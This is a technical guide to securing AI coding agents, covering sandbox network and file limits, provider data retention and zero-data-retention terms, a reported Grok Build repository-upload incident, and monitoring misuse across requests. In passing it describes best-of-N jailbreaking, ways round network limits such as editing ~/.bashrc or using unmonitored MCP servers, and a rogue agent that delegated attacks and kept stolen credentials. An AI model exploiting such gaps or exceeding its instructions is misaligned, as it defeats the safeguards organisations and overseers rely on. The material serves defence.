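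Claude Code's `allowedDomains` sandbox setting doesn't limit traffic from outside the sandbox, such as traffic from hooks and local MCP servers. As of July 2026, according to Anthropic, it doesn't limit the WebFetch tool either, so an organisation that wants to restrict which web pages the tool can fetch needs separate permission rules for it. In Codex, an allow rule for a command also exempts that command from the sandbox's network limits.

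To cover all of this traffic, a team has to put the whole agent behind a proxy or firewall and include the model provider in the list of allowed destinations. A company's existing web proxy may help, but it usually permits far more than an agent needs. *Behind the Corporate Firewall* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the company's proxy carries traffic through the corporate network, while Codex's own proxy can refuse destinations that the company's proxy would permit. By default, Codex's proxy can pass its traffic on to the company's, and a request must then satisfy both.

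### Why network limits depend on file limits

Network limits don't work without file limits, because a command that can edit `~/.bashrc` can add an upload command that runs in the developer's next ordinary terminal, where no proxy applies. File limits alone don't stop the agent from uploading the project's source code, which most sandboxes have to let it read.

kai_kou explains in *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった* that programs such as `kubectl` and `terraform` can fail in Claude Code's sandbox because they write outside the project. Version 2.1.216 added an option to leave file writes open and restrict only the network. This setting still stops a direct upload, but it permits the `~/.bashrc` attack. It is a reasonable choice inside a disposable virtual machine. On a developer's laptop, it is safer to add an `allowWrite` entry for the folder the program needs to write to.

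A domain list doesn't cover local sockets, which let programs on the same machine communicate without using the internet. Codex's proxy blocks them all by default, and a user can allow the ones a tool needs.

### A project with three destinations

A JavaScript project might get its packages from npm, keep its code on GitHub and have tests that query an internal database at `10.0.4.12`. Fetching the code and installing the packages during set-up requires different connections from the task itself.

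| Destination | During set-up | During the task | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allow | Block, unless the task adds or updates packages | New downloads fail, but installed packages still work |
| `github.com` | Allow | Block, and have a developer push the result | Fetching and pushing fail, as do packages that come directly from GitHub |
| `10.0.4.12` | Block, unless set-up loads test data | Allow, with an account limited to test data | Database tests fail, but other tests can run |

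For the task phase, the Codex settings would be:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "10.0.4.12" = "allow" }
```

For set-up, the list would contain `registry.npmjs.org` and `github.com` instead. Some packages also download prebuilt programs during installation, often from hosts such as `githubusercontent.com`, which an exact rule for `github.com` doesn't cover. The missing entry is usually the blocked host shown in the error, but someone should check why the package needs that host before adding it to the list.

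Blocking a package registry can disrupt much more than one command. Rig Research's *Agent runtime installs* (2026) describes a plan to limit agents to certain IP addresses and block npm, which would have broken every task on a repository with a `package.json` file because those tasks ran `npm install`. Rig Research switched to domain rules that permit the npm, Python and .NET registries, GitHub and Anthropic. A team that installs packages before the agent starts can keep the registry blocked during the task.

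The database is harder to allow than the websites. Its connection settings must use its IP address, because Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses. The program that connects to it must also support a SOCKS5 proxy, which carries traffic other than web requests, and many don't. If the connection fails, the tests can use a disposable database inside the sandbox instead.

A network rule only controls whether the agent can reach the database server. The database account's permissions determine whether the agent can read customer records or delete a table. Using an account that can access only invented test data limits the damage from a mistake or a prompt injection.

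### Package mirrors and cached search

A package mirror is a server that holds copies of packages from public registries such as npm. The agent can install packages from the mirror without direct access to npm, and the company can check packages before anyone installs them. If the mirror doesn't accept uploads, an attacker also can't publish stolen code to it. But the mirror will still deliver a malicious package if the company copied one without noticing, and developers may have to wait for new versions.

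A rule for a mirror can be limited to one folder. GitHub's documentation for Copilot, in an April 2026 copy, uses the example `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`, which permits that folder and everything below it, but not another project's folder on the same server. If the mirror has a private address, a team using Codex has to use the mirror's numerical address or turn on `allow_local_binding`, as with the database. Turning on that setting also opens other private destinations.

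Agents also use the web to look up documentation. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can search without fetching live pages or needing network access for its commands. This prevents an attacker from putting instructions on a page and having the agent fetch them immediately. The search also doesn't contact the attacker's server, so it can't send that server a secret hidden in a web address.

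The cached search index can still contain hostile text, and OpenAI advises users to treat its results as untrusted. It may also lack documentation for newly released packages. Users can switch to live search or turn search off. Live search becomes the default when Codex runs with full access. OpenAI's own managed policy permits only cached search.

### Agents in the vendor's cloud

The developer's laptop and office firewall don't limit a cloud agent's connections. The vendor's environment settings do.

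As of May 2026, Codex cloud gave set-up scripts full internet access, then turned it off and removed any secrets the user had configured for set-up before the agent started. An instruction injected into the source code therefore couldn't use those secrets or send the code out during the task, as long as nobody had turned on internet access for the agent.

A malicious package can still act during set-up, because installation scripts run while internet access is on and the secrets are present. A compromised dependency could steal those secrets before the agent reads any files. A team can reduce this risk by pinning package versions and giving set-up only the credentials it needs. Business and Enterprise users with access to an environment share its cache, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so a compromised installation could affect more than one person's work.

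Users who turn on internet access for the task can choose a preset list called Common dependencies. Willison counted 71 domains on it in June 2025, and the May 2026 version also has 71. They include `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, and several let anyone with an account upload files. The preset prevents many broken installations, but a project that uses only npm doesn't need most of these domains. Users can instead start with an empty list, which takes more trial and error but gives the agent fewer places to send data.

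These settings predate the relaunch that *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced on 30 September. The new version's defaults may differ, so it's worth checking them during setup.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's default environment for Claude Code cloud sessions has Limited network access, which lets the agent reach package registries and other domains on an allowlist while it works. This is more convenient than an offline task phase because the agent can add a dependency without a settings change, but it also leaves a connection open to sites that may accept uploads.

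GitHub's Copilot coding agent has a firewall that is on by default. It always allows the GitHub hosts that Copilot needs, and a recommended list adds package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and hosts for downloading test browsers. Repository administrators can add their own domains or turn off the recommended list. GitHub says that turning off the list is likely to increase the risk of unauthorised access, but if the firewall stays on, removing those hosts should reduce what the agent can reach.

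When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This makes a missing dependency easy to diagnose and alerts reviewers to a possible injection.

The firewall covers only processes that Copilot starts through its Bash tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps, so a malicious package in a set-up step could send data out without producing a warning. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

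### Connecting a cloud agent to a private network

A cloud agent can't normally reach a company's internal database or test server. The new Codex Cloud can connect to them through Tailscale, which makes software for private networks. According to Tailscale's October 2026 description, a user creates a login key in Tailscale and adds it to the Codex environment. Each cloud machine joins the private network when it starts, and Tailscale removes the machine after it goes offline.

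By default, Codex could reach nearly everything on the private network. Tailscale recommends attaching a tag such as `tag:codex` to the key, so that the cloud machines get their own access rules instead of inheriting the key creator's. The company can then allow machines with that tag to reach only one test database. Tailscale also recommends setting an expiry date for the key and, on its Premium and Enterprise plans, logging network traffic.

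The connection supports web requests and can carry other TCP traffic, including most database connections, through a proxy. It doesn't support SSH or Tailscale's own naming system, and other machines can't open connections to the agent. For the example project, the tests would have to use the database's IP address or an ordinary host name that resolves to it, and the database program would have to work with the proxy.

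The list of allowed public domains matters more when the agent also has a private connection to internal systems. An agent that can read an internal database and reach `github.com` can copy data from the database to GitHub. If a task needs internal access, it is safest to install the required packages beforehand and block the public internet while the agent works.

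## Setting what the provider may keep

An outside model provider receives source code even when network limits are strict. The customer's account type, settings and contract determine what the provider may do with that code.

### Upload, storage, access and training

Four questions need separate answers: what data leaves the developer's machine, how long the provider keeps it, who may read it, and whether the provider trains models on it. Product settings often don't separate them clearly. For example, turning off training usually has no effect on uploads and may only shorten how long the provider stores the data.

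GitHub's policy for Copilot is easy to misread because it treats stored code differently from code used in a Copilot session. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub may train models on "interaction data" from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning as stored on its servers. But prompts, suggestions and code snippets from a Copilot session in a private repository count as interaction data. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, but not with outside model providers.

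Codex has two training settings for personal accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, says that OpenAI may train on Codex content unless the user opts out. A separate setting inside Codex controls training on "full environments", and opting out through ChatGPT or OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change it. Even after a user opts out, rating a response may make the whole conversation available for training.

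Anthropic has a similar exception. If its systems flag a consumer conversation for safety review, it may use the conversation to train models for its safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

In Cursor, Privacy Mode controls training and storage but not uploads. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* (June 2026 copy), requests go through Cursor's servers even when developers use their own API keys, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there. If a developer turns on indexing, Cursor also uploads the codebase in small chunks, including files that no task opens. It converts the chunks into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the code means, and discards the readable text.

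Cursor says nobody can turn the embeddings back into source code. According to its overview, it may also store file names, but *Privacy and Data Governance* describes the stored paths as obfuscated. A company whose file names reveal unreleased products may want to ask Cursor which is right.

### Terms by account type

Every account type sends the provider the code that the model works on, so the table covers only storage and training. The retention periods for personal ChatGPT plans come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), which refers to chats in general, not Codex specifically. The retention periods for Copilot business plans come from an undated Microsoft post.

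| Product and account | What the company keeps | Training | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Free, Pro, Max | Sessions, for 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | If the user allows it | May 2026 |
| Claude Code: Team, Enterprise, API | Sessions, for 30 days as standard | Only if the customer opts in | May 2026 |
| Codex: personal ChatGPT plans | Chats, until the user deletes them and for up to 30 days afterwards | Yes, unless the user opts out | June 2025 (storage), August 2026 (training) |
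| Codex: ChatGPT Business | Chats, until the user deletes them | No, by default | May 2026 (storage), August 2026 (training) |
| Codex: ChatGPT Enterprise | Nothing from the terminal and editor versions; cloud tasks follow the workspace's retention policy | No | May 2026 |
| Codex: API | Abuse-monitoring logs, for up to 30 days; some features store more | Only if the customer opts in | November 2026 |
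| Cursor: Privacy Mode off | Code, prompts and editor actions, with no stated period | Yes | June 2026 |
| Cursor: Privacy Mode on | Embeddings and file metadata, if indexing is on; repository copies while a Cloud Agent runs | No | May and June 2026 |
| Copilot: Free, Pro, Pro+ | Interaction data, including prompts and code snippets | Yes, unless the user opts out | March 2026 |
| Copilot: Business, Enterprise | No prompts from chat and completions in the editor; prompts from elsewhere for 28 days | Outside the April 2026 change | Undated (storage), March 2026 (training) |

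Business and API accounts protect data much better against training than against storage. Where a developer runs the agent can matter as much as the account. OpenAI's *Admin Setup* lists zero data retention (ZDR) for Codex's terminal and editor versions on ChatGPT Enterprise. If the same developer starts a task in Codex cloud, the workspace's retention policy applies instead. OpenAI says Enterprise owners can't set that retention period below 90 days.

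Claude Code's 30-day retention period doesn't apply to every copy either. Companies can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve records of their staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *API and data retention* (November 2026 copy) says transcripts of local Claude Code sessions available through the API are stored for six years by default. An organisation can set a shorter period, and the API doesn't capture local sessions under zero data retention (ZDR).

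According to the same page, Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. This appears to conflict with the 30-day standard in the company's May documentation. The page may be describing only what individual API features store, so customers who depend on a particular retention period should have it written into their contract.

How long a provider stores data doesn't determine who can see it. In ChatGPT Business, for example, OpenAI stores each user's Codex history, but other members of the workspace don't see it automatically. OpenAI says its staff can't review content from API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

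### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic doesn't store API prompts or responses after it has returned the response. OpenAI's version keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and prevents its main endpoints from storing responses, even if a request specifies storage.

Anthropic and OpenAI both still keep some temporary data for prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate calculations so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. This avoids a lot of repeated computation for a coding agent that resends its history with every request. Anthropic holds the calculations in memory until the cache expires. OpenAI may hold them in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours.

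Customers can't simply turn ZDR on. For Claude Code, Anthropic offers two separate arrangements:

- A commercial organisation that pays for the API can request ZDR, which then covers Claude Code when developers use that organisation's API keys.
- A qualified Claude Enterprise customer can request ZDR for Claude Code. The standard Enterprise plan doesn't include it.

Anthropic's Free, Pro, Max and Team plans don't offer zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI must approve an organisation before it can use ZDR on the API. An administrator can then apply ZDR to the whole organisation or to individual projects, and can also turn it off for one project, so an approval letter doesn't prove that a particular project has ZDR.

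Anthropic enables ZDR for one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account doesn't inherit it. Coverage also depends on how the developer logs in. If someone at a company with ZDR signs in to Claude Code with a personal Max account that allows training, Anthropic may keep that session for five years, even if the laptop and repository are the same. Anthropic recommends the managed settings `forceLoginMethod` and `forceLoginOrgUUID` to keep developers' logins inside the right organisation.

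ZDR doesn't cover every feature of the two APIs:

| Feature | Anthropic API with ZDR | OpenAI API with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model requests | Not stored | Not stored |
| Uploaded files | Kept until deleted or expired | Kept until deleted or expired |
| Batches of requests processed later | Kept for 29 days | Kept until deleted |
| Code that runs in the provider's containers | Container data kept for up to 30 days | Container data kept until the container expires or someone deletes it |
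| Agents that the provider hosts | Transcripts kept until deleted | Data kept until deleted |

Anthropic's API accepts requests for features that zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover. Its documentation describes using one as a choice to give up ZDR for that data, but a developer could make that choice without knowing it. When a customer uses Anthropic's configuration for health data, however, the API rejects requests for most uncovered features with an error.

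Claude Code on Claude Enterprise applies zero data retention (ZDR) more strictly than the API does. With ZDR on, Anthropic's servers disable features that have to store prompts or responses, and a developer who tries one gets an error. Claude Code also never asks these users to share a session transcript after a satisfaction survey. The customer loses some features but doesn't have to rely on each developer to know which ones store data.

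### Exceptions for law and misuse

Both companies reserve the right to keep some content despite ZDR. Anthropic may do so where the law requires it or where its automated systems flag a session for misuse, and it may keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. A false alarm could therefore lead Anthropic to keep a customer's proprietary code for that long. This risk matters for security companies because legitimate work on malware or software flaws can look like misuse.

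OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps flagged images for manual review. It can also notify a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero data retention (ZDR), if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Some of the strongest models have their own retention rules.

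Cursor's ZDR agreements with model providers have a similar exception. Its governance page says that providers never store code when Privacy Mode is on, but its overview, which is safer to rely on, says that they may store prompts that trigger an abuse detector. Cursor also labels some models as not covered by ZDR or requires an administrator to enable them.

Zero data retention (ZDR) generally covers the content of requests, not account records. Claude Code's usage statistics are exempt from ZDR if metrics are on. OpenAI keeps audit logs of administrative changes as usual under ZDR, according to its *Admin and audit logs API for the API Platform*, but these logs don't contain prompts or responses.

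### Copies on the laptop and with other companies

Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the developer's machine, under `~/.claude/projects/`. As of May 2026, it kept these files for 30 days by default so that developers could resume old sessions. Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't remove them. If a test prints a database password during a session, the password may stay in that folder for a month, and any program running under the developer's account can normally read it.

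Lowering `cleanupPeriodDays` shortens the time transcripts are kept, but older sessions are lost sooner. Hiding the home folder from sandboxed commands prevents those commands from reading the transcripts. Neither step affects copies that backup software has already made.

Other companies that receive data apply their own terms. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's ZDR covers data stored by MCP server operators or by websites the agent visits. A website may log the address the agent requested, including any private details in it, such as an internal project name in a search query.

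The model may also run on a different company's servers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and its retention policy applies, so a ZDR agreement with Anthropic isn't enough. Cursor adds its own servers between the developer and the model provider. With Privacy Mode off, some of the companies that run models for Cursor, including Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, may temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance.

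Cursor's Cloud Agents need a copy of the repository. Cursor encrypts the copy and, by its own account, deletes it when the agent finishes. Embeddings can last longer. Cursor deletes them after six weeks of inactivity, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Has anybody had to try to cleanup after having privacy mode disabled?*

### The 2025 preservation order

A court can order a provider to keep data past its normal deletion period. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve user content that it would normally have deleted. The details below come from OpenAI, which opposed the order.

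| Account | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| API without ZDR | Yes |
| API endpoints under a ZDR agreement | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

The order therefore covered a business that used the ordinary API, even though OpenAI didn't train on its data. It didn't cover ZDR traffic because OpenAI had not stored it. The exclusion for Enterprise conversations had a weaker basis, because OpenAI does store them. The court clarified on 27 May 2025 that the order didn't apply to them, but another court could decide differently.

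OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but on 22 October the company still held some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it. An API prompt from April, normally deleted by the end of May, could still have been in storage almost five months later. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that it had not given any to the newspaper.

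The case is strong evidence that ZDR protects against orders to preserve existing records. The evidence is weaker for files and batch jobs, which OpenAI may store even for ZDR customers. ZDR terms also allow legally required retention, so they would not prevent a future order from requiring a provider to start storing new traffic.

### Grok Build in July 2026

Contracts and settings are useful only if the software's uploads match what customers think they agreed to. xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploaded far more than its users had reason to expect.

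cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, tested version 0.2.93 on an ordinary consumer account. The researcher, who publishes under that name, sent the agent's traffic through a proxy that could decrypt it. Some test files contained unique markers, so that cereblab could recognise them in the captured data. The traffic included two relevant channels, one for requests to the model and another for storage.

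In the largest test, the repository held about 12 GB of random files that the agent had not read. Requests to the model came to 196,705 bytes, or about 192 KB. The storage channel had moved 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped the capture. The ratio, based on the large chunks that made up almost all of the upload, is:

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,800

The model requests were far too small to contain those files, so Grok Build must have uploaded them separately. The upload was still going, so 5.10 GiB is a minimum for this run. That is less than half the repository, so the test doesn't prove that all 12 GB would have arrived.

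In a test on a much smaller project, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded a git bundle, a single file that packs a repository together with its history. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle and found a marked file that the agent had never opened. The same test on another project gave the same result.

cereblab had switched off "Improve the model" before the test on the small project, and the upload happened anyway. The server's settings also still listed uploads as enabled. The switch concerned training, and users had no obvious sign that it left uploads on.

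The upload is more serious because the bundle includes the repository's history, which keeps any password that a developer committed and later deleted. Grok Build also sent a `.env` file that it had read, without removing the fake passwords inside. These weren't formatted like real access keys, so the test can't rule out a filter for strings in that format.

cereblab didn't test whether Grok Build uploaded files that git had been told to ignore. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported that running the tool in a home folder uploaded SSH keys and a password manager's database. If that is accurate, the uploads weren't always limited to files in a repository, but it is one user's account.

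This behaviour was not normal for coding agents. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle in cereblab's comparison.

### xAI's response and what remains unverified

On 13 July, the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories. In six more runs, cereblab saw no storage uploads. The server was now sending a setting that disabled them, so xAI had made the change remotely. xAI could reverse it the same way, because a later build, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code.

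xAI said that it had turned off default retention for all users from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised that everything uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted." The company also pointed users to a `/privacy` command. cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled retention and did not block uploads.

On 15 July, xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload system in it, including a function that now only returns an error. The code doesn't show what happened to data already on xAI's servers.

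xAI also said that it had respected users' choices when they disabled data upload. That fits cereblab's result only if xAI meant a different setting from "Improve the model". Its statement that it never stored code from enterprise teams with ZDR leaves a gap too, because it doesn't establish whether Grok Build sent their repositories in the first place.

Musk defended keeping some data, saying it was useful for debugging. Gergely replies in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that git history and `.env` files are no use for debugging. A copy of the current files might help an engineer reproduce a fault, but that would hardly justify collecting years of history and readable passwords by default.

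TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* reports that no independent audit has confirmed the deletion. xAI had also not explained why it collected whole repositories, how long it kept them or how many users were affected. cereblab's captures prove that xAI's servers accepted the uploads, but not that xAI trained on the code or that anyone read it.

TNW dates the analysis's publication to 12 July, while Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026) gives 10 July. xAI therefore changed its retention default either the same day the findings were published or two days later.

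Anyone who used the affected version on a real project should replace every password and key that the agent read or that appears in the repository's history. Those credentials remain usable while the user waits for proof of deletion.

### Questions to put to a provider

Customers can read a provider's promises in its contract and capture network traffic to see what its software sends. They can't observe storage, staff access or deletion from outside, so they have to rely on audit reports or written commitments for those.

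| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the agent upload files that no task opens? | A traffic capture from a test repository with marked files |
| Can the provider change what the agent uploads without an update? | Documentation of its remote settings, and a local setting that still blocks uploads when the server enables them |
| How long does the provider keep prompts, files, logs and transcripts? | A contract or current policy that gives a period for each, for the customer's own account type |
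| Does ZDR cover this team's work? | Written confirmation that names the organisation, and the retention settings for the project or workspace in use |
| What happens if a developer uses a feature outside ZDR? | An error when someone tries it with harmless data, or a written retention period for that feature |
| Who can read stored code? | Access rules that cover staff, contractors and the customer's administrators, and an independent audit of them |
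| Can any content train a model? | Contract terms that cover ratings, feedback reports and flagged sessions as well as ordinary use |
| What can the provider keep after a misuse flag or court order? | The exact exceptions, the longest retention period and any duty to notify the customer |
| Which other companies receive the code? | A current list of subcontractors, and the retention terms of each one and of every connected tool |
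| Has the provider deleted data that it promised to delete? | An independent auditor's report that covers backups and copies held by subcontractors |

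## Detecting misuse when prompts are not stored

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can check each request for misuse as it arrives, but it discards the text afterward and can't compare it with later requests. It can therefore miss attacks in which each request looks harmless on its own. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different solutions for their strongest models. Their rules affect which models a company with strict confidentiality duties can use in a coding agent.

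### Requests that look harmless on their own

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A developer could have a good reason to ask either question, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

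Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Suppose each variation has an independent 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one of 300 works is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

When one of 300 variations of a request gets past a system that checks each request separately, a system that examines all 300 together may still detect the failed attempts around it.

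Real attacks can also involve several agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that targeted about 50 organisations, citing Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Questions about breaking into servers are normal from a security company but suspicious from an accounting firm that has never asked one before. To notice such a change, a monitoring system needs some record of the account's usual activity.

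Single-request checks are more useful for coding agents than for products that send each question separately. Codex resends the session's history with each request, so a check on the latest request can cover most of the session, at least until the harness replaces the history with a summary. The check can't cover other sessions, other accounts or helper agents with their own histories, and cross-request monitoring can help mainly in those cases.

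Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ZDR. These results could reveal an account that repeatedly makes obviously harmful requests. They are less useful in Houze's example, because a classifier would probably rate both questions as harmless.

### How the rules changed during 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic required prompts and outputs from both models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including for business customers who already had zero data retention (ZDR).

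The requirement also applied in other companies' products. GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, required data retention. Amazon Bedrock customers who used Fable 5 had to let Amazon share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

Microsoft reportedly reacted within a day. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) cites a Verge report, based on unnamed sources, that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the new terms. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* says Microsoft was worried about employees sharing customer information and other confidential material. Both articles date from June, so they aren't evidence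 of Microsoft's current policy.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 on 12 June for a reason unrelated to the retention rule. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned on 1 July, after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. The retention rule was still in place.

Some organisations avoided Fable 5 because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that it could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

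OpenAI, by contrast, said on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across related interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

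On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on its Fable models. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, Pogorelec described the release as a public beta.

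OpenAI planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By early December, neither the paper nor a rollout announcement was easy to find publicly, though OpenAI may have informed customers directly. A company that wants to rely on the system should ask OpenAI for the paper and confirm that its account has access.

### What applies to Fable and Mythos now

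Anthropic calls the models that need these extra safeguards Covered Models. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed them as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Any commercial customer can use the three Fable models, but only approved partners can use Mythos.

By default, Anthropic stores prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. Anthropic's staff can't normally read this data, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change.

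Other Claude models keep their existing terms. For example, AWS offers Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock with ZDR on by default (AWS, 2026). An organisation can therefore use a strong Claude model without the new retention rule, but the rule applies to the strongest one.

The rule can affect other models if a customer sets up its workspaces carelessly. Anthropic doesn't offer standard ZDR in a workspace where anyone can use a Covered Model, and Claude Code follows the settings of the workspace it connects to. If an administrator turns on retention in the main workspace so that three developers can try Fable, everyone else's requests in that workspace lose ZDR too. Creating a separate workspace for Fable is safer. On Microsoft Foundry, the customer needs a separate Azure subscription instead.

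The transitional option lets eligible organisations use ZDR with Fable for their own internal business applications. Anthropic intends it for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard for the company to hold their data. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts those it considers eligible. Others can apply, although Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that submitting the EFS form doesn't guarantee access.

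A company that uses Fable through another vendor's coding tool can't assume that its own eligibility for zero data retention carries over. Anthropic says certain products may offer zero data retention to their eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The company should ask the tool's vendor for written confirmation that covers the exact model. Zero data retention is not available for consumer accounts.

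Anthropic can change or withdraw transitional ZDR, and on Bedrock it already has an end date. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says, in a copy from 4 November 2026, that transitional ZDR lasts until 31 December. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to the models for up to 30 days, so a team could lose its current ZDR terms on 1 January without changing a setting. The page predates the public beta and mentions Fable 5 and 5.1 but not 5.2, so customers should check the date with AWS.

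### How the two designs work

Suppose a bank's developer uses Fable in Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the bank has turned on all the EFS options. The request and its answer go through the following steps:

1. The existing safety classifiers check the request singly.
2. The prompt and response go to the bank's own cloud storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
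3. The bank encrypts the data with its own keys, decides which staff can open it and logs their access.
4. Automated software reads a rolling window of stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to enter an internal database.
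5. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that the bank's security team can collect from storage or through an API. The alert contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to examine those in the bank's own storage.
6. The bank's staff decide whether the alert shows real misuse.

For Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in its own environment. Microsoft Foundry support wasn't ready when the beta opened. Anthropic's September plans also included Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec doesn't list it among the beta's platforms, so developers who sign in to Claude Code through Claude Enterprise should check whether EFS covers their sessions.

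OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also uses software to look for patterns across interactions. For ZDR customers, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is developing another option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

After an alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't get the content, but the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. If the customer wants to appeal, it can choose to share evidence. A security company may have to show OpenAI confidential work to prove that its malware research is legitimate.

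| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Latest announced status | Public beta for eligible customers, November 2026 | Testing with early customers, August 2026 |
| Where the content is stored | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a planned option |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
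| What the software reads | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| What the provider receives | Flags go to the customer; the announcement describes no separate alert to Anthropic | The alert's category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules |
| Who pays | The customer pays for cloud storage and data transfer; Anthropic charges no fee | The preview gives no price |

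Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. A company could use its own encryption keys and still store the data with Anthropic. An auditor should check all three settings, because a statement that the company "uses EFS" doesn't establish who holds its code or who can read it.

Reports also differ on how long customers must store the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can apply their own retention policies. Both articles predate the beta. A company should get the minimum period in writing before setting up automatic deletion, since deleting data too early could break the monitoring.

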